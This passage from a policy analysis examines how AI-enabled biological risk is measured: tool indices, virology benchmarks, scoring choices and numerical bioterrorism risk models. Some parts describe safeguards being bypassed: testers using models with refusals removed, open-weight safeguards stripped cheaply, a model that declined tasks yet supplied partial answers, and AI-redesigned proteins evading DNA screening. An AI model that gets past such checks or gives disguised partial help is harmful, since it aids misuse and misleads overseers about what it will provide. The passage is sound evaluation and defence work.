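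According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 61.5% of the high-concern tools (eight of the 13) were fully open source. Developers can't withdraw these tools, because anyone may already have a copy. A red rating has come too late to prevent their release, but it could still influence decisions about successors and about checks on materials.

Zakaria's slides show the composite results but not the formula behind them, and the choice of formula can change the ranking. Suppose, with invented ratings out of five, that one tool scores five for capability but one for availability because its developer keeps it private, while a second tool scores three on both. Averaging the ratings produces a tie at three. Multiplying them puts the second tool ahead, nine to five, and counting only the higher rating puts the private tool ahead, five to three. Multiplication suits an official who cares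 about what attackers can obtain today, while counting the higher rating suits one who worries that the private tool will leak.

The index therefore still depends on expert judgement. People decided which categories to search, which tools to shortlist, what counts as relevant to misuse, and where the cut-off between amber and red should be. The index is useful because it separates these decisions, so a critic could, for example, accept the capability ratings but reject the cut-off.

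The shortlisting also limits what the percentages mean. The 13 red tools make up 23% of the 57 shortlisted, but the team chose those 57 partly because they were advanced, so the percentage can't be applied to all biological tools. The same 13 are about 1.1% of the full 1,131, but that is no better as an estimate of the overall share, because nobody rated the other 1,074 in the same detail. The total also varies slightly between accounts, and Chan and colleagues put it at 1,107.

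Outsiders can't easily check the ratings because the index does not name the tools. In *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues (2026) interpret this as a deliberate choice to avoid showing misusers which tools to seek out. The choice is reasonable, but it weakens one of the main arguments for indicators. To study how the United States and Britain govern such tools, Manlangit and colleagues had to compile a substitute list from public databases, and they found that these omitted or misfiled several influential protein models. One remedy would be for a second team to rate the same tools in confidence and publish only how often the two teams agreed.

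A more basic problem is that a red rating doesn't oblige anyone to act. Manlangit and colleagues reviewed 18 American and British laws, policies and guidance documents relevant to protein-engineering tools and found no enforceable requirement that applies before someone makes or orders physical material. Their paper came out of a hackathon and had no independent legal review, so it may have missed something. If they are right, the index supplies the condition for an if-then rule but not the required response. Zakaria recommends that assessors urgently test the priority tools in greater depth, which is a sensible use of a red rating because a composite score justifies closer examination much better than it justifies a ban.

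### Keeping the ratings up to date

Most of the 57 tools had appeared within the 18 months before the team's research, so a rating exercise repeated every few years would miss many important developments. RAND describes existing assessments as mostly static and is developing a Risk Index Observatory to update them continuously.

RAND eventually wants automated web searches to find new tools soon after their release. A language model would make a preliminary assessment from the technical descriptions, and experts would review the tools that seemed most important. The public would see summaries and charts, while trusted government users would get more detailed ratings and early alerts. Officials could then at least see whether red tools are becoming more common, or whether the time between a tool's publication and its open release is shrinking.

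Automated sorting can miss harmful uses because it relies on what developers write about their tools. A developer may describe a medical use at length without mentioning, or even noticing, a harmful one. The observatory's experts could check for this by fully assessing a random sample of the tools that the language model had discarded as unimportant. If they examined 100 and found no red tools, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 3% of the discarded tools deserved a red rating. With 2,000 discarded tools, that would still allow for nearly 60 mistakes, so the experts would need a much larger sample or several rounds of checks to be reassured.

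RAND also plans a calculator that developers can use to assess their own tools and find voluntary safeguards. RAND says the calculator will not serve as a safety certificate. This caution matters because developers would have an incentive to adjust their answers until the rating improved, especially if funders or journals started asking for ratings.

The observatory would still have difficulty with combinations of tools. Zakaria warns that the risk changes when a biological tool becomes part of an AI agent that can plan and repeat experiments. Two tools that each deserve a green rating might deserve an amber one together, and 57 tools can form 1,596 pairs. Assessors can't test every pair, so they would need a threat scenario to estimate which combinations an attacker would want.

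### A test case: viruses that infect bacteria

The National Academies' committee wrote in 2025 that no available tool could design a virus from scratch. On 17 September of that year, researchers posted a preprint about 16 working viruses with genomes designed by AI models, as Science News' *AI generated its first working genome* reported. Brian Hie, one of the researchers, said AI had never before successfully generated an entire genome. The journal Science published the study on 6 August 2026.

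In *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, King, Driscoll and colleagues used a known virus as a template for designing new ones. The new viruses infect bacteria and might help treat infections that resist other treatments. According to a news summary, Particle.news' *AI Designs Functional Bacteriophage Genomes That Kill E. Coli*, the models learned from about two million genomes of bacterial viruses, and the team excluded viruses that infect people. The team tested 302 designs, and 16 worked.

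The new viruses cast doubt on only the broader of two conclusions in the committee's report. That conclusion, that no tool could design a virus from scratch, now looks out of date, although the use of a template leaves some room to argue. The narrower conclusion covers only transmissible agents that could cause an epidemic or pandemic, so a virus that infects bacteria doesn't contradict it. *AI-Enabled Biological Design and the Risks of Synthetic Biology* (2026), another commentary from the University of Virginia, quotes the narrower conclusion. But it also repeats the broad one, nearly five months after the preprint, without mentioning the new viruses. Written judgements can go out of date quickly, even among people who follow the subject, which supports the committee's own case for continuous monitoring.

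The data indicators would probably have missed this result. Both of the committee's examples involve datasets that link viral sequences to either the severity of disease or the course of outbreaks. The bacterial-virus models learned largely from the sequences themselves, which the committee had named as an exception to the general scarcity of good biological data. Officials could have added a trigger for any large collection of viral genomes, but such collections were already common, so the trigger would have been met from the start and would not have helped them predict when the new ability would arrive.

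The committee's fourth example comes much closer. It tells officials to assess the risk if AI models could "predictably" generate a new virus able to replicate. Officials could reasonably disagree about whether this condition had been met. Only 5.3% of the designs worked, which doesn't sound very predictable, but if each new design had the same independent chance of working, a team that tested about 55 would have a 95% chance of at least one success. A numerical threshold, such as one success in every hundred designs, would have settled the matter.

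If officials had used such a rule and followed preprints, they could have started their assessment in September 2025. Waiting for journal publication would have delayed it by almost eleven months. The rule would not have predicted the result in either case, because it applies only to models that already exist. It could still have given warning of a more dangerous ability, because a large gap remains between designing a virus that infects bacteria and designing one that could cause a pandemic.

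An assessment using the committee's four factors would probably not have led to strong restrictions. The technology worked, but its users were specialists with a laboratory. The viruses would make poor weapons against people because they don't infect humans. The team had also left human viruses out of the training data as a precaution. The most useful response might have been to look for similar models trained without that precaution and to publicly revise the 2025 judgement.

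People noticed the result without a formal rule. Zakaria's slides from January 2026 list it among recent leaps in capability. Outsiders cannot tell whether the Global Risk Index had already rated the underlying models red, because the names of the tools in the index are private. If independent reviewers could open a confidential record of past ratings after an event like this, they could see whether the index tends to flag tools before or after they surprise people.

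The committee's warning that AI-designed toxins might evade the checks suppliers run on synthetic DNA orders fared better. In October 2025, a different group of researchers published evidence from computer tests that some AI-redesigned proteins could get past screening software. According to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*, screening companies had distributed fixes by then. The researchers had measured a specific weakness, and the screening companies could act on it without anyone estimating the probability of an attack.

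The committee's list omits automated laboratories. All four of its examples concern data or AI models, even though the committee expected that such laboratories might one day ease the physical work of building and testing designs, which it regarded as a major barrier. In 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks linked GPT-5 to an automated laboratory and tested over 36,000 different reaction mixtures in six rounds. Hindustan Times reports that the cost of ingredients for making a standard protein fell by about 40%, from $698 to $422 per gram, although people still had to keep the laboratory running. That protein is harmless, and the experiment doesn't show that such a laboratory could produce a pathogen. But the hours of skilled human work needed in each round would be a simple indicator to track, and companies could report it without revealing anything dangerous.

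## How tests of language models are turned into indicators

RAND Europe's index of biological tools depends on experts' ratings of what each tool might do. Assessors can test a language model more directly, by giving it questions and counting the correct answers. Before they can report a score, they have to choose a capability, write and check tasks, measure how well specialists do, get the model to perform at its best and decide what counts as correct. Each step affects the score, and some can determine whether the model appears to beat the specialists.

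### Choosing what to test

*Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, by Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, argues that tests should assess capabilities rather than specific pathogens or threat scenarios. Lists of dangerous pathogens set clear boundaries, but they miss threats nobody has thought of yet and can give a false sense of security. The paper proposes starting from the categories of risky research that biologists have spent years defining, and giving priority to capabilities that could help start a pandemic, because toxins and non-contagious agents are self-limiting. This would mean less attention to small attacks, which are nearly all those on record.

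Test makers have only partly followed this advice. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit that tests models for AI developers, built its Human Pathogen Capabilities Test around a few pathogens that a panel of experts considered especially open to misuse. It's also hard to choose a capability to test without knowing roughly who would use it. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) defines four kinds of attacker, from novices working at home to groups with hundreds of researchers, and considers which abilities would help each. The lab chose to test expert-level scientific knowledge, which it expected to help trained people most, and laboratory troubleshooting, which it expected to help novices significantly as well.

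Shanghai AI Lab also thought that autonomous biological research, the use of biological tools by language models, and general-purpose biological models could give attackers a qualitatively different level of help, but it left all three out because no standard benchmarks existed for them. Convenience also shaped how it used the benchmarks it had. It dropped two parts of LAB-Bench, a collection of biology research tasks, because they contain images. It ran four other parts that require outside tools without giving the models any, and warned readers to interpret those results with caution.

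The lab concluded that it could not rule out that most of its 18 models had reached its early-warning level for biological and chemical risk. For biological risk, that conclusion covers only abilities that were easy to test, and the untested ones may matter more.

### Writing and checking the questions

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which Götting and colleagues published in April 2025, illustrates the remaining steps. SecureBio developed it with the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), a commentary linked to the test's makers, 57 virologists helped develop its 322 questions. Many questions came from problems in the virologists' own experiments, and many include an image. The writers tried to avoid questions that a web search could easily answer.

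The questions cover practical work with viruses, especially troubleshooting failed experiments. SecureBio left out general molecular biology and overtly hazardous material. A high score is therefore a sign of skill that would help both honest researchers and attackers, but it does not show that a model can explain how to make a weapon.

In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, Ho and Berg (2025) of the research organisation Epoch AI judged VCT substantially more informative than two other common tests. In one of these, ProtocolQA, which is part of LAB-Bench, AI systems look for errors inserted into published laboratory protocols. Ho and Berg doubt that these errors resemble real ones and point out that an attacker could look up the correct protocol. The other, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), covers hazardous knowledge, but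 its questions often read like a science quiz, possibly because it was intended mainly for research on making models forget dangerous information.

Specialists review questions before they go into a test like VCT, because a flawed question can raise or lower scores. Chan and colleagues warn that a model can solve some tests based on genetic sequences using simple statistics, such as the length of a sequence, without any biological ability. Wrong answer keys usually lower scores. If 10% of the keys were wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score only about 90%, and its developer might spend months trying to fix mistakes the model hadn't made.

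Test makers also revise their questions. By July 2026 VCT had 279 questions, down from 322. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which uses the newer version, does not explain the reduction. A 13% reduction in the number of questions could change the score of an unchanged model, so comparisons across versions need care.

### The scoring rule and the expert baseline

Each VCT question presents four to ten statements, and a respondent gets credit only for selecting every true statement and no false ones. Guessing therefore rarely works. Someone who tossed a coin for each of six statements would get all six right once in 64 attempts on average, compared with once in four for guessing on a multiple-choice question with four options.

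The rule also makes scores look low and differences look large. Suppose a virologist judges each statement correctly 80% of the time, and the judgements are independent. On a question with six statements, the virologist would get full marks only 26% of the time (0.8⁶). Someone who judged 90% of statements correctly would get full marks 53% of the time, about twice as often.

To measure the expert baseline, SecureBio gave virologists questions from their own sub-fields that they had not helped write or review. According to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), experts taking tests in this format had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resources except language models and colleagues. The virologists averaged 22.1% on VCT, according to the announcement *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*. OpenAI's o3, the best model at the time, scored 43.8%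 and outscored 94% of the virologists. If every question had six statements, these scores would correspond to judging about 78% and 87% of statements correctly.

The 94% figure compares the model with each virologist separately, on questions within that person's specialty. This is fairer than comparing two averages, because no virologist works in every sub-field. But the virologists worked alone and in a hurry, whereas someone with a failed experiment would normally ask colleagues and might spend days on the problem. The baseline is therefore probably well below what a working laboratory can do.

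Other baselines are weaker. The 60.5% baseline for WMDP's biology questions comes from only two experts, who worked without outside resources. Shanghai AI Lab found that every model it tested beat this baseline, including Qwen-2.5-7B, which is small enough to run on a laptop and scored 73.5%. On ProtocolQA, however, the same model scored 19.4%, while experts scored 79%. An official who saw only one of these results could conclude that the model knew more than experts or far less, depending on the test.

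### Getting the model's best performance

A model may score below its real ability for reasons that a determined user could overcome, so testers try to get the best performance they can. For SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, OpenAI switched off its biological content filters and provided a "railfree" version of the model without learned refusals. OpenAI suggested ways to improve the model's performance, but SecureBio kept control of the methods.

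Trivial formatting details can affect test scores. Reflection AI found that some models copied a dollar sign from the instructions into their answers, which made the scoring program treat clear answers as missing. It corrected the problem before scoring.

Differences between testers can matter more. On BioLP-Bench, another test of finding errors in protocols, experts score about 38%. Shanghai AI Lab recorded 45.1% for OpenAI's o4-mini, which is above the expert score, whereas AI Frontiers gives 34% for the same model, which is below it. The cause is unclear, but testers can differ in how long they let a model reason and which AI system they use to grade the answers. An if-then rule based on this test would therefore need to specify those settings as well as the score.

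The way testers count refusals can also change a model's score. A model that refuses 90 of 100 questions and answers eight of the other ten correctly scores 8% if testers count refusals as wrong answers and 80% if they leave them out. The lower figure is a reasonable guide to how much the model helps someone who asks it directly. The higher figure is closer to what the model knows, but it is based on only ten questions, which may be the least sensitive.

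Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 refused to answer over 90% of the questions on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test but did better than GPT-5.5 on the ones it answered. SecureBio accounts for refusals when it compares models, while Reflection AI counts any refusal on its virology test as a wrong answer. Counting refusals as wrong answers is especially questionable for open-weight models, since RAND found that users can remove these models' safeguards cheaply and easily.

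Even refusals are hard to count. SecureBio found that a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 sometimes declined a task but then supplied part of the answer. A program that only looked for statements of refusal would have made the model seem safer than it was.

### Where models stood in 2026

In April 2026 the pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% on VCT in SecureBio's testing, higher than any of the virologists. Among the models SecureBio had tested, only Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had previously outscored every virologist. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to a limited group of organisations in June, then scored about 54%, according to SecureBio.

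Open-weight models also score well above the experts. Reflection AI compared its own open-weight model, Beam, with 12 others on only the 107 VCT questions without images. Experts scored 21.1% on these questions. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, had the highest score at 56.4%, and Beam scored 52%. These results do not show that GLM-5.2 knows more virology than GPT-5.6 Sol, because Reflection AI left out the 172 questions that require images.

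The scores are also less precise than they look. SecureBio gives a margin of 0.3 percentage points for GPT-5.5, which is so small that it probably covers only the variation between repeated runs of the same questions. If the 322 questions are treated as a random sample of all those virologists might have asked, the margin is about 5.5 points, or about nine with 107 questions. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than these margins suggest, because the models answer the same questions. Even so, assessors can be much more confident that the leading models beat the expert average than that they have ranked those models correctly.

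### Putting different tests on one scale

A score of 60% might be excellent on one test and poor on another. Justen, whose 2025 data supplied much of a chart by Ho and Berg, made scores comparable by dividing each one by the expert baseline. A result of 1 means the model matches the experts' score, and 2 means it scores twice as high.

Suppose experts score 80% on one test and a model scores 88%, while on a harder test the experts score 20% and the model 40%. Dividing the model's score by the experts' gives 1.1 for the easier test and 2.0 for the harder one, so the model seems to have a much larger lead on the harder test. But the ratio can't exceed 1.25 on the easier test, because the maximum score is 100%. If we compare mistakes instead, the model's lead is larger on the easier test, where it makes 40% fewer mistakes than the experts (12 instead of 20 per 100 questions), than on the harder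 one, where it makes 25% fewer (60 instead of 80).

The table applies the method to the best scores that Reflection AI recorded among the 13 open models on four of SecureBio's tests.

| Test | Expert reference | Best open model | Score divided by reference | Highest possible result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 33% (above the median expert) | 59.3% | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 31% (above the median expert) | 61.0% | 2.0 | 3.2 |
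| VCT, questions without images | 21.1% (experts' score) | 56.4% | 2.7 | 4.7 |
| World-Class Biology | 14% (above the mean expert) | 47.9% | 3.4 | 7.1 |

World-Class Biology has the highest ratio, 3.4, but it's not obviously the most worrying result. The test covers knowledge that only a handful of specialists have, so almost any individual expert will do badly on it. The high ratio may mainly reflect how much more the model has read than any one person. The pathogen test, which is closer to what an attacker might need, has a much lower ratio because its experts did better.

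The expert references also differ. Some are scores above the expert median and one is a score above the expert mean, and the median and mean can differ considerably if a few experts do unusually well. After the division, readers can't tell which average was used, how many experts took the test or how long they had.

On its public dashboard, SecureBio combines its tests differently, into a Bio Capabilities Index that uses the same method as Epoch AI's general index of AI capabilities. The method estimates test difficulty and model ability together from the pattern of scores, so it doesn't need human baselines. SecureBio also runs every model with identical settings, which should prevent disagreements like the one over o4-mini. The index is useful for following a trend, but a rise could come from improvement at harmless biology or at something more dangerous.

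### Questions, written answers and agents

Knowledge questions are popular because they cost little to run and a computer can mark them. Ho and Berg found in 2025 that automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological-risk tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. But multiple-choice questions differ from laboratory troubleshooting, because someone with a failed experiment has no list of statements to choose from.

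Written answers are closer to real use. World-Class Biology has 96 free-form questions, and its experts specified what a correct answer must contain and which errors would disqualify it. Reflection AI had three AI models grade the answers against these criteria and decide by majority vote. All three were also being tested, so each helped grade its own answers, although one did the grading in a compressed version. The detailed criteria should limit any resulting bias, and human experts could check for it by regrading a sample.

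Agent tasks give the model software and a goal. Reflection AI ran two computational design tasks from SecureBio's ABC-Bench, with ten cases in each. Beam had narrowly come first on the pathogen test and tied for third on VCT, but it came eleventh out of 13 on both agent tasks. The best model at answering questions may therefore not be the best at agent tasks, so a threshold based only on knowledge questions could flag the wrong models.

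With so few cases, minor scoring decisions matter. Beam passed 23 of its 28 completed attempts on one task, or 82%. Reflection AI had excluded two attempts that ran out of time, and counting them as failures would have reduced the result to 77%. On the other task, Beam averaged 28% over all attempts but 52% when only the best of three attempts at each case counted. The higher figure is more relevant to an expert who can recognise a good answer. The average is probably a better guide to how much the model would help a novice, who may be unable to tell good answers from bad ones.

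Testers also have experts talk to models without a fixed list of questions. For GPT-5.5, three of SecureBio's biologists spent about 22 hours doing this. In one conversation, the model proposed experiments that largely matched an unpublished study. A fixed test probably wouldn't have revealed this, but another team couldn't easily repeat the conversation or compare it with one they had with a different model. Experiments with human participants can measure more directly how much a model helps people in practice, though they take longer and cost more.

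### Agents that run biological tools

Separate ratings of language models and biological tools can miss what the two can do together, as the Frontier Model Forum warns in its July 2026 brief. Suppose a protein-design tool is rated moderate because only specialists can use it, and a language model is rated low because it can't design proteins itself. If the model learns to operate the tool, a beginner could ask for a design in ordinary language. The combination would deserve a higher rating, but neither original rating would change.

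The Frontier Model Forum therefore wants evaluators to test whether agents can choose suitable tools, carry out several steps in sequence and improve their results over repeated rounds. It also wants to know whether an agent could rebuild a restricted tool from published papers. SecureBio has started to measure this with a test called ReproBAIT, in which agents try to reproduce published biological AI tools. GPT-5.6 Sol recovered an average of 82% of the original tools' performance. Some indices give a tool a lower rating when its developer keeps it private, but that restriction offers less protection if an agent can rebuild most of the tool from its paper.

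Another SecureBio test, ABLE, has agents use biological tools in nine protein-design tasks. It covers an ability that Shanghai AI Lab had to leave out in 2025, but the evidence is still limited. Only three of the nine tasks have expert baselines, and GPT-5.5 refused most of the tasks so often that SecureBio could draw few conclusions about the model's ability.

### Leaked questions and secret questions

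If a test's questions and answers get into a model's training data, the model may remember the answers instead of working them out. Suppose a model would normally score 40% on a test of 300 questions, but 30 of them have leaked and it gets all of those right. Its score rises to 46%, even though it has learned nothing useful about biology. This is a particular risk for WMDP, whose questions are public.

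Keeping questions private reduces the risk and avoids publishing material that might help an attacker, but it also makes results harder to check. Ho and Berg give the example of a planning exercise that Anthropic used to assess Claude Opus 4. People using only the internet scored 25%, and Anthropic's threshold for significant additional risk was five times that score, which would be 125%. Readers couldn't tell whether anyone could reach that threshold because Anthropic had not stated the range of possible scores, though doing so would hardly have helped an attacker.

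Ho and Berg add that developers have an incentive to test too little or to underreport what they find, since a worrying result could require costly safeguards, so they think outside testers may deserve more trust. An outside organisation can keep its questions private and publish the scores. It may also share the questions with developers who want to run the tests themselves, as Reflection AI did when it ran SecureBio's tests, but each additional copy makes a leak more likely.

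The outside organisation can partly solve this by keeping a second set of equally difficult questions that no developer has seen. A model that scored much higher on the shared set would probably have seen some of its questions. With 150 questions in each set, however, chance could easily produce a gap of up to about 11 percentage points, so this check would miss leaks that raised the score by less than that.

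## The case for numerical risk models built on scenarios

People who favour numerical risk models want to combine biology test scores with threat scenarios, because an official can't work out from a score alone how much likelier an attack has become, and a scenario usually leaves out how hard each step is. They take the list of steps from a scenario, use test and trial results to put a number on as many steps as they can, ask experts to estimate the rest, and multiply the numbers.

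According to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, people in finance use "risk modelling" to mean a mathematical representation of a system, while people in AI policy, including the drafters of the European Union's code of practice, mostly mean a step-by-step account of how a risk could turn into harm. Such an account doesn't need figures, whereas a numerical model requires its author to state figures that other people can challenge.

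### Scenario, probability and consequence

*Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI on the Deliberate Biological Threat Landscape* (Walsh, 2024) treats risk as a set of triplets, (Sᵢ, Pᵢ, Cᵢ), where Sᵢ is a scenario, Pᵢ is the probability that somebody carries it out successfully, and Cᵢ is the consequence, for example in deaths. Walsh divides each scenario into five steps (idea, acquisition, production, weaponisation and delivery) and multiplies their probabilities to get P. To isolate the effect of AI, an assessor writes a version of each scenario with AI and one without it, then compares P × C for the two. AI adds to the risk if P × C is higher in the version with AI.

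Walsh tried this on data from an OpenAI experiment in which 100 people wrote answers to five planning tasks. Half had a chatbot and the internet, and half had only the internet. Experts marked the answers for accuracy out of ten. Walsh treated each mark as a probability, so four out of ten became 40%. He then drew a mark at random for each of the five tasks, multiplied the probabilities, and repeated this 10,000 times. The average chance of success was 0.5% without the chatbot and 1.7% with it. He assumed that a successful attack would kill 100,000 people, which gives 500 expected deaths without the chatbot and 1,700 with it.

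Walsh offers these figures only as an illustration, since writing a good plan is very different from carrying it out. Because he multiplies five steps together, a gap of roughly one mark out of ten on each (44% instead of 35%, say) triples the risk. According to Walsh, OpenAI found no statistical difference between the groups, so much of the apparent increase of 1,200 deaths could be chance. A risk model that uses trial results has to carry their margin of error through the calculation.

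Walsh deliberately kept the consequence the same in both versions. A more severe agent may be harder to acquire and may provoke a faster public health response, so greater severity need not mean more deaths. He also saw little evidence in 2024 that AI could produce designs that ordinary engineering would never reach. He thinks some inputs should stay unmeasured, and that nobody should make and test agents that an AI tool predicts will be highly dangerous just to find out how good its predictions are. Assessors therefore have to use safer proxies or state the tool's ability as an explicit assumption.

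Researchers have built similar models for other kinds of misuse. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) starts with a set of scenarios and a baseline without AI, then estimates how each factor in a scenario changes with "key risk indicators". It joins the factors in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of one event can depend on another.

In biology, it's harder to match indicators to steps. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes the measured help from AI as large for information (where tests are already saturated), substantial for design work, and low and uncertain for the whole chain of steps. An assessor who used a knowledge score to adjust every step would therefore probably overstate the danger.

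### A lone attacker in six numbers

Many AI developers run biological tests, but few people have tried to work out what a given result would mean for the chance of an attack. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), does this for one narrow scenario, in which one to five people, acting without direction from a state or organisation, make and deliberately release a contagious virus that kills at least 10,000 people. The scenario excludes states, larger groups such as Aum Shinrikyo, and agents that don't spread between people. Righetti chose such attackers partly because they are among the least able to succeed today, so AI has the most room to improve their chances. He suggests reading the result as a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI.

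His model multiplies six numbers:

A × L × O × R × E × D = expected deaths per year

A is the number of people with a given education and enough money. L is the share of them who could make a known virus under ideal laboratory conditions, and O is the share of those who would also overcome practical obstacles, such as obtaining supplies and avoiding the police. R is the share who would try in a given year. E is the chance that a release grows into an epidemic with at least 10,000 deaths, and D is the number of deaths in such an epidemic.

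Righetti estimates the first four numbers separately for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, people with first degrees in science or engineering, and others. The table multiplies his point estimates for a world in which AI provides no further help.

| | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (A) | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make the virus in a laboratory (L) | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
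| Would also overcome practical obstacles (O) | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| People able to do both | 20,100 | 66,000 | 66,000 |
| Would try in a given year (R) | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million | 0.01 per million |
| Attacks per year | 0.0060 | 0.0020 | 0.0007 |

Together the groups would carry out about 0.0087 attacks a year, or one every 115 years. Righetti gives each attack a 20% chance of becoming an epidemic, so the yearly probability of an epidemic is about 0.17%.

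In this calculation, row O is the share who succeed. Righetti's summary tables label it as the share who "would still be caught or stopped", but that must be a mistake. His detailed table gives similar figures as success rates, and he explains that PhDs do better because they can offer more convincing reasons for their work. Also, if the figures were the share stopped, the version of the model with AI would give about 2.4% a year, more than twice what he reports.

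The row has another inconsistency. The value for the two larger groups is 33% in the summary, 26% in the detailed table and 50% in the accompanying text. These give baselines of 0.17%, 0.16% and 0.20% respectively, so the choice hardly matters here.

### Why the simulation gives a different answer

Righetti's own baseline is 0.15%, slightly below the hand calculation. It is the median result of a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws each input at random from a range, multiplies the draws and repeats this 100,000 times. Ninety percent of the results fall between 0.02% and 1.4%.

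The median can differ from the product of the point estimates because most of the ranges are lopsided. For example, Righetti puts science graduates' laboratory success at 1%, within a range of 0.1% to 4%. The geometric midpoint of that range is about 0.63% (the square root of 0.1 × 4). If the simulation centers its draws on that midpoint, more of them will fall below 1% than above it, which lowers the result. Adding up three groups has the opposite effect, because any one of them can occasionally come out very high.

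His figures for deaths are also medians, although he calls them expected deaths. Multiplying 0.15% by his 2.5 million deaths per epidemic gives 3,750 a year, but he reports 2,000, with a range of 146 to 35,000. An expected value usually means the average over all outcomes, and rare catastrophes raise that average far above the median. If the simulated results are roughly lognormal, as that range suggests, their average would be around 7,000 to 9,000. A finance ministry weighing deaths against costs would normally want the average, so the headline figure may understate the risk.

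### What AI would change

Righetti next assumes that AI crosses two hypothetical thresholds, each defined by the result of a trial. In one trial, AI raises the share of science graduates who can complete the laboratory work for a known virus within three months by ten percentage points. In the other, graduates with AI write attack plans that a panel of judges scores at seven out of nine. Teams with only the internet scored 3.5 in an earlier RAND exercise.

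Righetti estimates that if AI crossed both thresholds and nobody added safeguards, the yearly probability of an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to about 1.0%, with a range of 0.15% to 13%. The number of people able to make a virus would rise elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the probability would rise only sevenfold because most of the newly capable people are less inclined to attack than the biology PhDs who dominate the baseline.

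A hand calculation with the same assumptions gives about 1.4%, or 1.1% with the detailed table's figures for row O. The next table divides the hand-calculated increase of about 1.2 percentage points among Righetti's changes, in the order shown.

| Change | Percentage points added |
|---|---|
| Science graduates' laboratory success rises from 1% to 11% | 0.40 |
| Biology PhDs' laboratory success rises from 20% to 40% | 0.12 |
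| Others' laboratory success rises from 0.1% to 1% | 0.12 |
| Science graduates and others become twice as willing to try | 0.57 |

Only the change in the top row comes from the trial. Righetti assumes the other changes, reasoning that an AI system able to help graduates would probably help other people too, and that more people would attempt an attack if they expected it to work. The effect measured in a trial could meet his threshold exactly and still account for only a third of the increase in risk.

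The size of each row's effect depends on the order of the rows. If willingness doubled while ability stayed the same, the probability would rise by only 0.05 points. Most of the 0.57 arises because the extra willingness applies to many more capable people. Righetti finds the same interaction in his simulations. Expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if he raises only science graduates' laboratory success, to 10%, and below 33,000 if he raises only their willingness, to one per million. Doing both raises expected deaths above 100,000.

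The planning trial doesn't appear in the table because Righetti leaves row O unchanged. AI would help people with practical obstacles, but the people who newly pass the laboratory step would be less capable than those who could pass it before, and he assumes that these effects roughly cancel. This is plausible, but it means that half of his threshold doesn't visibly affect the estimate.

He also models a more severe case in which AI helps discover a virus that judges think could cause an outbreak like COVID-19. He raises the deaths per epidemic from 2.5 million to ten million, and the chance that a release becomes an epidemic from 20% to 30%. The yearly probability reaches 1.3% and the deaths reach 52,000. Most of the additional deaths come from assuming that AI makes the epidemic worse, which Walsh declined to do without evidence.

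### Evidence and guesswork

Righetti's best-supported estimates are those for the number of people and the deaths per epidemic. He based the first on American data on degrees and wealth, scaled up to the world, and the second on natural pandemics, although nobody knows how well they represent a deliberate one. Even the estimate of deaths depends heavily on a few extreme events. Most of his sources imply an average of 1 to 4.5 million deaths per epidemic, but this falls to between 0.4 and 1.1 million if he excludes epidemics that kill more than 100 million people.

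Laboratory success is much less certain. An earlier panel of 12 experts put novices' chances between zero and 5% and those of highly skilled people between 55% and 75%. A separate survey by the Forecasting Research Institute implied chances of about 1% for science graduates and 11% for biology PhDs. Righetti adopted the 1% estimate but raised the 11% estimate to 20%.

The chance of success also depends on how long an attempt lasts. Righetti estimates that of the would-be attackers who put in a month of work, about a third would continue for three months and 8% for a year. According to the survey's figures, people who work for at least six months account for 85% of science graduates' chances of success. To raise the overall success rate much, AI would have to help people who give up early succeed. This is a reason to run trials for about three months, although trials of that length provide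 little evidence about the few who persist.

He estimated a 20% chance that a release becomes an epidemic by multiplying three guesses: a 40% chance that a suitable known virus exists, a 50% chance that the attacker identifies it, and an 80% chance that it then spreads. The result is 16%, which he rounds up. He drew heavily on private conversations with experts and withholds some details for security reasons, so readers can't check much of the reasoning. In the survey, opinions on whether such a virus exists clustered at opposite extremes.

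Willingness to attack is probably the weakest input. Righetti's review of past cases suggests about 0.01 attempts per million people a year, and a comparison with plots against American presidents suggests about 0.1. Survey answers for science graduates ran from 0.01 to 100 per million. Public records may also miss a lot. For one toxin, they show about one incident in the United States every three years, but some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year intend to use it.

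Biology PhDs make up less than 0.1% of the people in the model, but they account for about 70% of the attacks in the hand-calculated baseline. Righetti estimates their willingness at 0.3 per million, with a range of 0.03 to 3. At the top of that range, the baseline would be about 1.3% a year without any help from AI, almost as high as the hand-calculated figure with both thresholds crossed.

Righetti estimates the chance of an attack, whether or not it becomes an epidemic, at about 1% a year, with a range of 0.1% to 8%. History can't narrow this range much. If the annual chance were 1%, there would be a 74% chance of seeing no attack in 30 years. At 0.1%, that chance would be 97%, and at 8% it would be about 8%. So three decades without an attack is evidence against the highest figures but barely helps us choose among the others.

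### Eleven reviewers

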